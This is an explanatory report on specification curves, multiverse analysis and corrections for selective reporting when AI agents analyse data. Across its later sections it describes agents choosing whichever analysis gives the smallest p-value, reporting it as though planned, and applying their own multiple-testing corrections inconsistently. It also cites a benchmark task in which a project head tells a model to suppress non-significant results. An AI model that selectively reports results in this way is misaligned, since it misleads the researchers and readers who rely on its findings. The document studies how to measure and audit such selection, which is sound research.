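All 90 specifications for callbacks agree on the sign of the effect, but this agreement is weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.125. In a quarter of the shuffled datasets, all 90 estimates also had the same sign, and Simonsohn and colleagues count each such tie as half. The strong evidence about callbacks comes from the size and significance of the estimates. For hurricanes, nearly 99% of the estimates have the predicted sign, but the curve as a whole looks like those from data with shuffled names.

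This test's false-positive rate stays at 5% even if some specifications understate their uncertainty, because the same error affects the shuffled data. But the third finding in the table is significant by one summary and not by the other two, so an agent could still be selective by choosing the summary after seeing the results. The plan therefore has to specify the summary in advance.

### A reference set made by agents

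Someone still has to list the options, and one person will miss some. In Miao and colleagues' *agentic bootstrap*, agents generate the specifications. For the immigration question, the researchers added a neutral persona to the two opposed ones and collected every model the agents fitted, including those the agents chose not to report. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed the quality checks and an AI review of their methods. The whole set cost about $100.

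The *m-value* shows where a reported result lies within this set:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

For example, one human analysis gave a z-statistic of −12.2. About 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a value that low or lower, so the human analysis has an m-value of 0.03. Unlike a p-value, which describes how the result of a fixed analysis would vary across samples, an m-value describes how the result varies across analyses of the same data.

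The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single specification.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. If those were random draws from the agents' set, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

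However, an AI reviewer had checked the agents' specifications and corrected their uncertainty calculations where needed, while the researchers chose the human specifications based only on the team's views and whether there was a usable z-statistic. A team that understated its uncertainty could therefore fall in the tail without having selected anything. About a fifth of the human specifications also used a type of model that no agent had produced.

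The set represents what particular agents try under particular prompts. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with Codex, the human results ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), but both sets came from the same design. *ForkSCOPE* points out that the agents worked within seven kinds of choice fixed in advance, so the set may leave out other kinds of important decisions. The agents also had to produce ten models in every round, which probably spread the results more widely than if analysts had each chosen one model. Gunsilius and colleagues note that the m-value gives the opposed personas equal weight, and a different mix would change it.

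The m-value also can't show whether a typical result is correct. If the lottery happened to give places to people who were about to earn more anyway, most specifications would show a gain, and a reported gain would look typical. Detecting a chance pattern like this requires other samples, but the agentic bootstrap reruns agents on the same sample. A small m-value doesn't prove a result wrong either, since few agents may think of the best analysis.

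### Whoever defines the set can tilt it

Suppose the data from the job-training trial show a significant gain in pay but not in hours or employment. Then 8 of the 24 specifications (33%) support the course. Either side could change this share by adding outcomes that look reasonable. A supporter could add two more measures of pay, one from a questionnaire and one that includes bonuses. If these also show a gain, 24 of 40 specifications (60%) support the course. An opponent could instead add debt, benefit claims and self-rated health. If the course affects none of them, support falls to 8 of 48 (17%).

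Weak specifications can hide a real effect. If the course helps people find jobs in other cities, the 12 specifications that drop everyone who left the city will drop many of the people it helped.

Specifications that omit an important variable can also produce a false effect. If people choose whether to take a course, and graduates, who tend to do better anyway, are more likely to join, every specification that ignores education will tend to show a gain. A test that shuffles who took the course does not catch this, because shuffling also breaks the link between education and joining. With enough data, the specification curve as a whole will be significant even though the course has no effect.

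In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe one such dispute, about technology and teenagers' well-being. One team ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that any association was small. Another team disagreed with some of its choices, built its own curve from the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

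One reply is to require a justification for each specification. Simonsohn and colleagues include only those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate another. For instance, log(*x* + 1) and log(*x* + 1.1) count as one option. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sets a stricter standard. As Rohrer and colleagues summarise it, specifications belong together only if they measure the same thing equally well, estimate the same effect and have similar precision. When researchers don't know whether two sets of controls are equivalent, they should build a separate multiverse for each.

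This would remove hours and employment from a grid about pay. It would not settle which controls an observational study needs, because that depends on what causes people to join the course and what affects their pay, and researchers often disagree about these causes. Rohrer and colleagues add that, without a preregistered set, researchers could decide which specifications are equivalent after seeing which ones support their result. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes preregistration in its guidance on multiverse analysis, along with checks of whether specifications are defensible and equivalent.

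Agents can follow such a rule if their instructions and tools separate the steps. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied the method to 324 papers with Claude models. The agents that rebuilt and reviewed the data were not allowed to relate any outcome to the treatment. One agent fixed the grid and the method of calculating uncertainty before any agent estimated an alternative specification. No agent could read published critiques of the paper it was analysing, which might have suggested specifications that break the result. These rules prevent agents from biasing the grid in response to the results, but an agent that understands the topic poorly can still choose a poor grid. The agents reported how many specifications kept the direction of the paper's claim, and that count should be read with the same caution as "18 of 24".

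**Sets drawn up by opponents.** Another option is to let people who disagree build the set of specifications. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* describes adversarial collaborations, which publish the strongest results each side can get from the data. The two sides often still disagree, but readers can see which assumptions divide them. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes drawing on a wider group of researchers. Agents could imitate this with little effort if one drafted a grid for a supporter of the course and another for an opponent, both using only the codebook. But two agents built on the same model may overlook the same options.

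**Weighting.** Researchers can also weight the specifications so that neither side gains votes by adding near-copies. If pay, hours and employment each count for a third of the total, the supporter's two extra measures of pay don't increase pay's share. But someone has to choose the weights, and an opponent could object that debt deserves a share too. In *Milliways*, Sarma, Hwang and colleagues leave more of these choices to readers, who can use a tool to view only part of the set, such as the specifications they accept.

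Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values as a reasonable first summary when all the options seem plausible. The average weights every specification equally, so near-copies of the same analysis still count extra. It also isn't a valid p-value, because when there is no effect it can fall to 0.05 or less in up to 10% of datasets.

### What can a reader conclude?

Hullman doubts that researchers will agree more easily on a set of specifications than on a single one. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, she describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her own studies and add a multiverse analysis. The study compared how well people labelled images when shown a model's uncertainty in different ways. Claude Code varied the statistical models and summarised the results by how often they were significant. This was much faster than doing the work herself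 or asking a student, but methodologists warn against this kind of summary.

The percentage of specifications that show an effect is misleading because only one process produced the data, and the specifications are not a random sample of possible models. If 75% of them show an effect, there isn't necessarily a 75% chance that the effect exists, since the figure changes whenever someone adds another version of the same model. Rohrer and colleagues mention researchers who call this error the "illusion of probability". Those researchers recommend treating every result in the set as possible, however rare it is. This is sensible only if every specification in the set is justified.

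A multiverse does support some narrower conclusions. If every specification gives much the same answer, a reader who accepts any one of them can accept that answer. Rohrer used a specification curve this way to argue that birth order has little effect on a range of personality traits. If the specifications disagree, the reader can see which choices the reported result depends on. Researchers then need a clearer estimand, a better measurement or a stronger theory to determine which choice is right, because the disagreement alone does not show this.

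Running every reasonable specification is often most useful when it shows that a finding is fragile. Suppose an agent that has searched widely reports a gain in hours among women, adjusted for age only, and the gain disappears in most equivalent specifications. A reader can then discount the finding without knowing how many other analyses the agent tried. If the gain persists, it could still be a chance difference in this sample, because all the specifications use the same women.

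### Robustness checks can be selected too

A robustness requirement is a narrower safeguard than a multiverse. It keeps one main analysis, but the researcher may claim a result only if it survives certain additional checks. A multiverse doesn't need a main analysis or a set standard that results must meet. For the job-training trial, the requirement could be that pay rises significantly in the main analysis and that the estimate stays positive in two checks, one using the questionnaire and the other dropping the highest earners.

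If the researcher fixes the main test and the checks in advance, requiring a result to pass the checks as well as the main test can only lower the false-positive rate. The reduction may be small if the specifications are similar, and passing ten near-identical checks adds little to passing one. For example, when the test statistics from two specifications have a correlation of 0.95, a false positive in the first is also significant in the second about 70% of the time.

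The researcher can also select which checks to report. Suppose a fragile result has a 50% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent. It will pass all three checks named in advance 12.5% of the time. If an agent runs ten checks and reports any three that pass, it will have three to report about 95% of the time. Rohrer and colleagues note that researchers can also omit whole multiverse analyses that don't support their main conclusion.

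An agent can also search hundreds of specifications for one that passes the robustness checks and report it as its main result. Hullman expects automated review to make robustness testing routine, and expects authors to respond by building the tests into their research from the start. This will catch many fragile results early. But when the list of checks is fixed and public, an agent can tailor its results to pass them, so its search needs the same limits as any other.

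### Trying to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to spend more effort trying to disprove findings. They contrast empirical science with software, where an agent can run its program to see whether it works, so each attempt rules out some wrong programs. An agent that keeps reanalysing one dataset has no such test, they argue, and mostly finds more explanations that fit the data. They therefore conclude that its findings are only hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

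For claims without an experiment, Fa and Culjak propose a *falsification-first* standard, under which a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. The agent has to propose other explanations and run checks that should break the conclusion if it comes from confounding, selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Authors would submit code that runs, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack the main claim. Researchers could once say that such checks took too long, but Fa and Culjak argue that this excuse is weaker when an agent can run a refutation with as little effort as the original analysis.

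Their demonstration is less convincing than the proposal. Two agents using GPT-5.2-Codex analysed the same American health survey, one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to show no association. The first found a significant association (p = 0.0006) and the second did not (p = 0.855). But the prompts set most of the differences between the analyses. They required the first agent to use the survey's weights and adjust for a long list of factors, and the second to ignore the survey design and adjust for little more than age and sex.

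The two results are also compatible. The first agent estimated that people with vitamin D levels 10 nanomoles per litre higher scored 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression scale. Converted to the same unit, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small difference, so a reader who compares only the p-values will wrongly conclude that the results conflict.

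Fa and Culjak don't prescribe particular checks, but *negative controls* fit their standard well. A negative control is a comparison where the true effect must be zero, so a clear difference indicates a problem. One kind uses a *placebo outcome*, which the treatment cannot have changed. If people choose whether to take the job-training course, an agent can apply its specification to their pay in the year before the course. An estimated gain of 100 euros would suggest that the people who joined already earned more. Another kind replaces the treatment, for example by comparing people who signed up for a course that has not started yet with people who did not sign up. If those who signed up already earn more, the same difference could explain the apparent benefit of the course.

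Negative controls are good at detecting systematic differences between groups, but worse at detecting a lucky result from a search. In a randomised trial, a false positive for later pay is only modestly more likely than usual to fail a placebo test on earlier pay. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, it will pass about 80% of the time. The agents in the employment trial could therefore have passed many such checks. A holdout or new data would be a much better test of their findings.

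An agent that runs many refutation attempts can also wrongly reject a sound claim, because each placebo test adds another chance of a false alarm. Balani and Panda found that a language model told to be critical may cast doubt on a real effect. Such an agent therefore needs a fixed list of checks and a correction for how many it runs, just as the original analyst does.

Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system in which agents design a series of falsification tests, as evidence that error control is feasible. POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It can combine e-values as it adds tests and still control the false-positive rate. If it multiplies them and each stays valid given the earlier results, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 under the null hypothesis.

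Fa and Culjak still see a gap, because POPPER's tests only reanalyse existing databases. In one of POPPER's errors, an agent found a significant link between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in one type of blood cell, and took this as evidence of regulation that did not exist. In such a case, the statistics can be valid even though the biological conclusion is wrong, and discovering the error may require a laboratory experiment.

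## Can a p-value be corrected after an agent has searched?

Trying to refute a finding can show that it is wrong, but it doesn't make the p-value any less misleading. A team that did not restrict its agent beforehand and has no new data can still try to correct the p-value for the search. The simplest correction uses the number of tests recorded in the run log. Suppose an agent ran 20 tests on the job-training data, and the smallest p-value was 0.002. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 20 to get 0.04, which is still significant at the 0.05 level.

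### Why counting the logged tests is not enough

This correction is valid if someone fixed the list of 20 tests before looking at the data. If the course has no effect, the chance that any of the 20 tests gives a p-value of 0.0025 or less is at most 5%, so it doesn't matter how the agent picks among them. But a run log lists only the tests the agent ran on this dataset. With different data, the agent might have run other tests, or more of them.

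An analyst who plots earnings for men and women, then tests only the group with the larger gap, logs a single test. Correcting for one test doesn't change the p-value, so the false-positive rate remains 9.75%. An agent can also produce false positives by choosing when to stop. Suppose it runs up to 20 independent tests, corrects each p-value for the number of tests so far, and stops at the first result that is significant after correction. Although its count is always accurate, the agent will report a false positive in about 17% of datasets with no effect.

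Agents often make corrections of this kind unprompted, and Gunsilius and colleagues found them unreliable. In the New Jersey minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. It used the Holm correction, which, like Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. When the researchers ran Sol again on random subsets of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194. For a p-value of 0.027, a count of 6 gives a corrected value of 0.16, and any count above 37 gives 1. The corrected p-value therefore depends on how many tests a run happened to include.

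Sol's list of 26 was also incomplete, because in 25% to 36% of repeat runs, Sol chose an analysis that was not on it. The researchers counted 129 different analyses across those runs. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a p-value below 0.0004.

Agents don't apply their corrections consistently either. In the employment trial, Sol and Sonnet corrected every significant finding they led with, and Opus corrected 96%, but Luna corrected only 58%. No agent gave the corrected p-value in the opening of more than a quarter of its reports of significant findings.

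### Thresholds that allow for any search

A safer approach is to correct for every analysis the agent could have chosen. *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) does this for linear regressions in which the analyst chooses the variables. With ten candidate variables, each one appears in 512 possible regressions, so the analyst could report any of 5,120 coefficients. The method widens the usual confidence intervals until all 5,120 simultaneously contain their true values in at least 95% of samples. The interval for the reported coefficient then has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value, whether the analyst chose the regression with a formal algorithm, by studying graphs or by trying regressions until one looked good.

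Statisticians call this *simultaneous inference*. It requires a smaller correction than Bonferroni because regressions on the same data overlap. For 5,120 coefficients, Bonferroni would require an estimate to be at least 4.42 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 1.96. Scheffé's method, an older simultaneous correction, requires 4.28 with ten variables and a large sample. Berk and colleagues show that their threshold is always lower than Scheffé's. The width of their intervals grows at a rate between √(log *p*) and √*p*, where *p* is the number of variables, depending on how the variables are related.

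A correction that is valid for any method of selection has to cover an analyst who always reports the most exaggerated coefficient, so an analyst who barely searches must apply the same correction. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) shows that inference after an arbitrary selection is equivalent to simultaneous inference, so no weaker correction gives the same guarantee.

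The larger problem for an agent is that nobody can list every analysis it might think of when asked to find something interesting. The method of Berk and colleagues assumes normally distributed errors with constant variance, and it needs a single outcome and a known set of variables. The agents in the employment trial also chose the outcome, the follow-up and the participants.

McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, avoid the list by setting one stricter threshold for everyone. They point out that correcting for the number of tests researchers run today can fail, because researchers may respond to a stricter threshold by searching more. In their model, a researcher collects one sample after another, tests each, and stops at the first significant result or at a deadline. They look for the threshold that gives a 5% false-positive rate *after* researchers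 have adapted to it.

The paper's 2022 revision uses evidence on how studies in the social and medical sciences proceed to derive a simple rule, which is to divide the significance level by five. At the usual 5% level, a result then needs a p-value of about 0.01 or lower, which means an estimate at least 2.57 standard errors from zero. The threshold stays valid when the tests overlap, and a journal can apply it without seeing any logs.

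That rule reflects the pace of human research. In the model, it corresponds to a researcher who has about an 80% chance of finishing each further test before the deadline and runs five tests on average. An agent can run another test in seconds. If the chance of finishing each test were 99%, the average in the model would rise to about 95 tests, and the threshold would have to fall to about 0.0005. A planned single test with 80% power at the usual threshold would have 59% power under the one-fifth rule and only about 25% at the 0.0005 threshold, so correcting for researchers who search would make those who don't much more likely to miss real effects.

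### Measuring how the agent chose

These corrections rely on either a count of tests or a worst-case assumption. Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They consider only datasets that have no effect and would lead the agent to choose the same analysis, and ask how often the p-value in those datasets would be at least as small as the reported one.

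Suppose an agent analyses the job-training trial and reports a gain in earnings among women, with a p-value of 0.03. Imagine 10,000 similar trials in which the course has no effect on women's earnings. A valid test gives a p-value of 0.03 or less in 300 of them. If the agent chooses this analysis in 20% of those 300 trials, it reports 60 of them. If it chooses the analysis in only 1% of the other 9,700, it reports another 97. Of the 157 reports a reader would see, 60 (38%) have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.38, which is weak evidence of a gain.

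The general formula follows from the same steps. Let *u* be the reported p-value, *a*₁ the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at most *u*, and *a*₀ the rate at which it chooses the analysis otherwise. If the null hypothesis is true and the test is valid, then:

- the probability that the p-value is at most *u* and the agent chooses the analysis is *u* · *a*₁
- the probability that the p-value is above *u* and the agent chooses the analysis is (1 − *u*) · *a*₀

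Dividing the probability of a favourable choice by the total probability of choosing the analysis gives:

corrected p-value = *u* · *a*₁ / (*u* · *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) · *a*₀)

The *selection multiplier* is the corrected p-value divided by the reported one. It measures how many times more likely the agent is to choose the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the reported one than it is overall. In the example, the multiplier is about 13. The table shows how the correction for a p-value of 0.03 depends on the agent's behaviour.

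| Chosen when favourable (*a*₁) | Chosen otherwise (*a*₀) | Corrected p-value | Selection multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.058 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.38 | 13 |
| 20% | 0% | 1 | 33 |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If an agent looks at a hundred results but would report the same analysis whatever they were, its p-value needs no correction, yet a Bonferroni correction would multiply it by a hundred. Bonferroni can also be too lenient for a particular analysis, if the agent rarely reports that analysis and does so almost only when it is significant.

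### Replaying the agent

To estimate these two rates, a team would ideally replay the agent on new datasets. Since it has only one, it uses random parts of that dataset instead:

1. The agent completes its analysis on the full data and saves a script that reruns only the analysis it chose. The team freezes this script.
2. The software draws many random subsamples without replacement. In the employment trial, each subsample had 200 of the 2,000 participants.
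3. The frozen script runs on every subsample. If it gives a p-value at or below the one the agent reported, the subsample is favourable.
4. The team resets the agent and replays it once on each of a set number of favourable and other subsamples, with the original prompt and no access to earlier runs.
5. After each replay, the agent describes its statistical model, null hypothesis, outcome, population and sample restrictions. It then sees the original agent's description and judges whether the two analyses are the same.
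6. The shares of matches among the favourable and the other subsamples estimate *a*₁ and *a*₀, which go into the formula.

The small subsamples help remove the lucky pattern that may have attracted the agent. A p-value of 0.03 means the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from zero. In a random tenth of the data, the same pattern averages only about 0.7 standard errors, so the subsamples behave more like new data from a trial with no effect.

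Statisticians often resample *with* replacement (bootstrapping), which creates duplicates. If a program draws 200 people with replacement from 2,000, at least one person will almost certainly appear twice. The duplicates would not be a problem for a fixed formula, but an agent that reads the file may notice the repeated rows and investigate or delete them. Its choices would then show how it handles odd data rather than how it would have analysed another trial. A subsample without replacement looks like an ordinary smaller trial. Gunsilius and colleagues also had to update the sample sizes in the codebook, because in early experiments agents noticed discrepancies and spent part of the analysis trying to resolve them.

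### Error rates and power

The correction brought Luna's false-positive rate close to 5%. The researchers counted a corrected result as significant only if a 95% upper bound on its p-value, which allows for the limited number of replays, was below 0.05.

| Data with no effect | Replays per dataset | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated employment trial (99 datasets) | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
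| Simulated employment trial (99 datasets) | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three published studies with a placebo treatment (102 datasets) | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

The 5.1% is 5 datasets out of 99, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. In 19 of the 99, no replay chose the original analysis again, and the researchers counted those results as not significant. Among the other 80, the rate was 6.3%. The published studies had only 34 datasets each, and the rate was 8.8% for the wellness scheme and the consumer survey and zero for the video study.

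A simpler test with a known selection rule gives more direct evidence that the method works. The researchers simulated 400 datasets with six independent outcomes and no effects. A program picked the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Without correction, this rule would give a false-positive rate of about 22%. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could calculate the exact correction. With 100 replays on favourable subsamples and 100 on others, the method led to the same conclusion as the exact correction in 98% of datasets.

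The correction also weakens the evidence for real effects. The next table shows how often each approach detected a true rise in employment.

| Test | Rise of 6.2 points | Rise of 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Single test of employment, fixed in advance | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| Luna's chosen analysis, run on new data | 67.9% | 98.0% |
| Luna's reported result, after correction | 49.5% | 87.9% |

For the smaller effect, the correction has about the same power as a single test on a holdout of half the participants. The holdout test needs no replays, but the team has to withhold the data in advance. More replays might raise the correction's power, since with the 240 used here the false-positive rate was only 2.0% in the matching simulation without effects.

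For the smaller effect, the published rates imply that none of Luna's 12 findings about outcomes the scheme did not affect remained significant after correction. This is encouraging, but 12 cases are too few to establish a rate.

An agent's own correction can reduce power even more. Gunsilius and colleagues examined 49 simulated datasets with a true effect on which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. Sol judged 30 findings significant, compared with 39 under a correction for how often it chose that analysis. The nine additional findings all had p-values between 0.003 and 0.02. The selection multiplier for this comparison was estimated from new simulated data without an effect, not from subsamples, so the result shows what a good estimate could achieve. A team with one real dataset would have a noisier estimate.

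### Two applications to real data

The correction does not always overturn a result. In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna survey data on 154,921 people in 46 countries, from the same survey programme as the immigration project. In the prompt, a fictional team that worked with groups in favour of more open immigration asked whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state and requested the most compelling finding for a policy roundtable.

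Luna ran the same regression for six policy outcomes. It led with support for helping the unemployed because this outcome had "the clearest negative estimate". Countries with an immigrant share ten percentage points higher had support 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123). In its log, Luna described the comparison of outcomes as a check on breadth that would not determine its choice.

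Luna's result remains significant after the p-value is corrected using the replays. For these, the researchers drew subsamples of 16 countries and kept all the respondents within each country. Luna chose its original analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, which gives a selection multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.030, and its upper bound is also below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for the six outcomes would have given 0.074, which is above that threshold.

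That verdict deserves some caution because the subsamples contained over a third of the countries, so any chance pattern in the full data faded much less than it would have in subsamples containing a tenth of them. The method also treats countries as independent draws from a population, which is doubtful for neighbours with similar histories and welfare systems.

The agent had selected a result contrary to what the team seemed to want, and other evidence also suggests that newer models resist this kind of steering. The researchers repeated the persona experiment of Miao and colleagues on a corrected copy of its data. With the original model, Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant effects in the direction of their assigned belief. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. Personas may not affect current agents as strongly as they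 did in the earlier experiment, although Luna still selects significant results when asked for a compelling one.

The other application was the New Jersey minimum-wage task, with data on 410 restaurants. Luna reported that the wage rise increased employment by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant. The researchers replayed the task with Luna on about 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants, then did the same with three other models.

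| Agent | Reported p-value | Chosen again, favourable subsamples | Chosen again, other subsamples | Selection multiplier | Corrected p-value (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 (0.052) |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 (0.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 (0.042) |

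None of the three OpenAI models' results remained significant once the researchers allowed for the limited number of replays. Luna's selection came from how it measured employment and whether it adjusted for restaurant chain. In both choices, it was at least twice as likely to use a given option when that option gave the smallest p-value. But it also had a default measure of employment, which it chose 39% of the time even when another gave a smaller p-value. That helps explain why its multiplier was so much lower here than in the employment trial, where the median was 19.

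This method can give a very different correction from counting tests. Sonnet reported looking at about 30 results, so a Bonferroni correction would raise its p-value to 1. But it chose the same analysis in about 90% of replays, whether or not the result was favourable, so its p-value needed no correction for selection.

### What the correction assumes

The method relies on the agent to implement its analysis correctly, describe it accurately and recognise when another run did the same analysis. Missing a fifth of the true matches in both groups of subsamples would leave the ratio of the rates, and therefore the correction, unchanged. False matches are more harmful. In the earlier example with rates of 20% and 1%, wrongly counting 1% of the non-matching replays as matches would lower the corrected p-value from 0.38 to about 0.24. For the three OpenAI models in the minimum-wage application,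 a separate Sol agent judged the matches, which reduces reliance on a weaker model but does not remove the problem.

The matching also does not account for how the agent calculated its uncertainty, because the method assumes that each analysis has one fixed way to compute a p-value. The guarantee therefore does not cover an agent that tries several kinds of standard error and keeps the most favourable. The codebook in the employment trial avoided this problem by prescribing a formula.

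**Stable selection at different sample sizes.** The team measures the agent's behaviour on small subsamples and applies the result to the full data. This can go wrong if the course has a real effect on an outcome other than earnings. Suppose it reduces debt by three standard errors in the full trial. The agent will usually lead with debt, and will switch to earnings only when chance makes earnings look even better. In a tenth of the data, the effect on debt averages only about one standard error. The agent will then choose earnings more readily, even when they look unremarkable, so the replays will underestimate how selective it was in the full trial. Running more replays would not correct the resulting error in the multiplier.

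The main simulations could not reveal this problem because they contained no real effects. The 12 datasets in which Luna led with an unaffected outcome are closer to the difficult case, but they cover only one pattern of effects.

The replays cannot estimate how the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result if the agent almost never repeats an analysis. Even in the employment trial, Luna repeated its original analysis in only about 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of others. A prompt like "find me something interesting" would make repeats even rarer. When repeats are too rare, the method treats the finding as not significant, which is safe but may discard a real effect. A narrower question makes repeats more likely.

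Subsampling works when the data consist of units drawn independently from the same population. As with a holdout, the software must keep related people together. The immigration application did this by drawing whole countries. Such grouping leaves fewer units to sample, and the guarantees hold only in the limit of many units. The current method doesn't cover time series or spatial data, where neighbouring observations depend on one another.

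The replays don't capture selection by the researcher, such as rewording the prompt after a dull report or picking one report from five separate runs. A team could replay a fixed procedure such as "run the agent five times and keep the smallest p-value" as a single unit, with five times as many agent runs, but it could not replay a person's judgment that one report looked better than the others.

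A similar gap arises when the model remembers a published study. It may choose the published specification on every subsample, which gives a multiplier of 1 even if the original researchers selected that specification after seeing the same data. Sonnet mentioned the source of the minimum-wage data in 18.7% of its sessions. Disguising the data reduced this to 10.6% and left the multiplier at 1.01, so recognition probably doesn't explain why the multiplier is so close to 1, though Sonnet may still have recognized the data in some runs.

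### The cost in agent runs

Checking one reported finding took 240 or 640 replays in the simulations, 1,000 in the immigration application and about 3,000 for each model in the minimum-wage application. Gunsilius and colleagues do not report what the replays cost. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues reported for a different model and task, 640 replays would cost about $1,075 and 3,000 would cost about $5,000.

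Most of this computing time goes to the agent's search, which in some experiments took up to 157,000 times as long as running the saved script, so the method sorts the subsamples with the script before it replays the agent. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between favourable and other subsamples also cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

Even hundreds of replays may give only a rough corrected p-value. In the employment trial, with 640 replays per dataset, the 95% interval for the corrected p-value had an average width of 0.71. The interval was wide because Luna rarely chose its original analysis on subsamples where that analysis was not significant. Such an interval is often precise enough to show that a result is unconvincing, but not to measure exactly how strong the evidence is.

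When the test compares a 95% upper bound with 0.05 and the number of replays is fixed, the theory guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most about 10% in large samples. This maximum falls toward 5% as the number of replays grows. The guarantee fails if the team keeps adding replays until the bound drops below 0.05, because that is another search for a significant result. The team therefore has to fix the number of replays before it starts and leave any pilot runs out of the final calculation.

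## Can reviewers, human or automated, detect selective reporting?

Journal reviewers usually have only the finished paper, not the original prompt, data and budget needed to replay an agent hundreds of times. A selectively reported result looks the same in the paper as a planned one, because in both cases the authors describe one outcome, one sample and one set of controls, and give reasons for them. A reviewer may wonder why the authors analysed only women, but many honest studies do that too.

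### What a run log adds

Suppose an agent runs four regressions on the job-training data and writes a paper about the last one.

| Step | Analysis | p-value | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay, all applicants, no controls | 0.61 | No |
| 2 | Weekly hours, all applicants, no controls | 0.44 | No |
| 3 | Pay, women only, no controls | 0.09 | No |
| 4 | Pay, women only, adjusted for age | 0.04 | Yes |

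A reviewer with the run log can see the three discarded specifications and make at least a rough correction for them. A Bonferroni correction for the four tests would raise the reported p-value to 0.16. The order of the tests also matters, because this agent restricted the sample to women after finding nothing in the full sample, and adjusted for age after seeing a p-value of 0.09. The same four p-values would be much less worrying if it had committed to step 4 at the start and run the others afterwards as checks. The log also contains the graphs and summary tables the agent saw before each choice, which can influence its choices just as test results can.

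Selection is easy to recognise once someone lists the discarded results, but in practice that list is hard to get. In one task from the benchmark *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a model receives the results of all 12 experiments, and the head of the project tells it to report only the significant one (p = 0.031) and suppress the rest. The model has to judge whether this is sound. The instructions also mention the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042, which the significant result does not meet.

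### The same auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues, who tested two automated scientists for selection, also measured how much logs and code help an auditor. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 of the systems' research projects, half of which had the problem, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each project had the problem. The model received the task description and rules for spotting the problem, along with either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

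| Problem | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor with only the paper flagged selection after seeing test results in 32% of the projects that had the problem and 25% of those that did not, a difference that could be due to chance. With the logs and code, its detection rate rose to 67% because it could compare the reported experiment with the others in the log. Its false alarm rate barely changed, at 27%.

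These rates are still too poor for automatic rejection, but a flag is a reason for someone to look at the log. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 100 of which report selectively. The auditor with full records would flag 67 of those 100, but also about 243 of the 900 sound papers, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

The experiment may also overstate how well the auditor would work in practice, since an editor wouldn't know in advance which problem to look for. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers planted examples, for instance by changing the code to put test data in the training set and altering the logs to match. Real cases may be subtler. However, the model dates from May 2025. Newer ones may read logs better, but no model can recover an omitted experiment from the paper alone.

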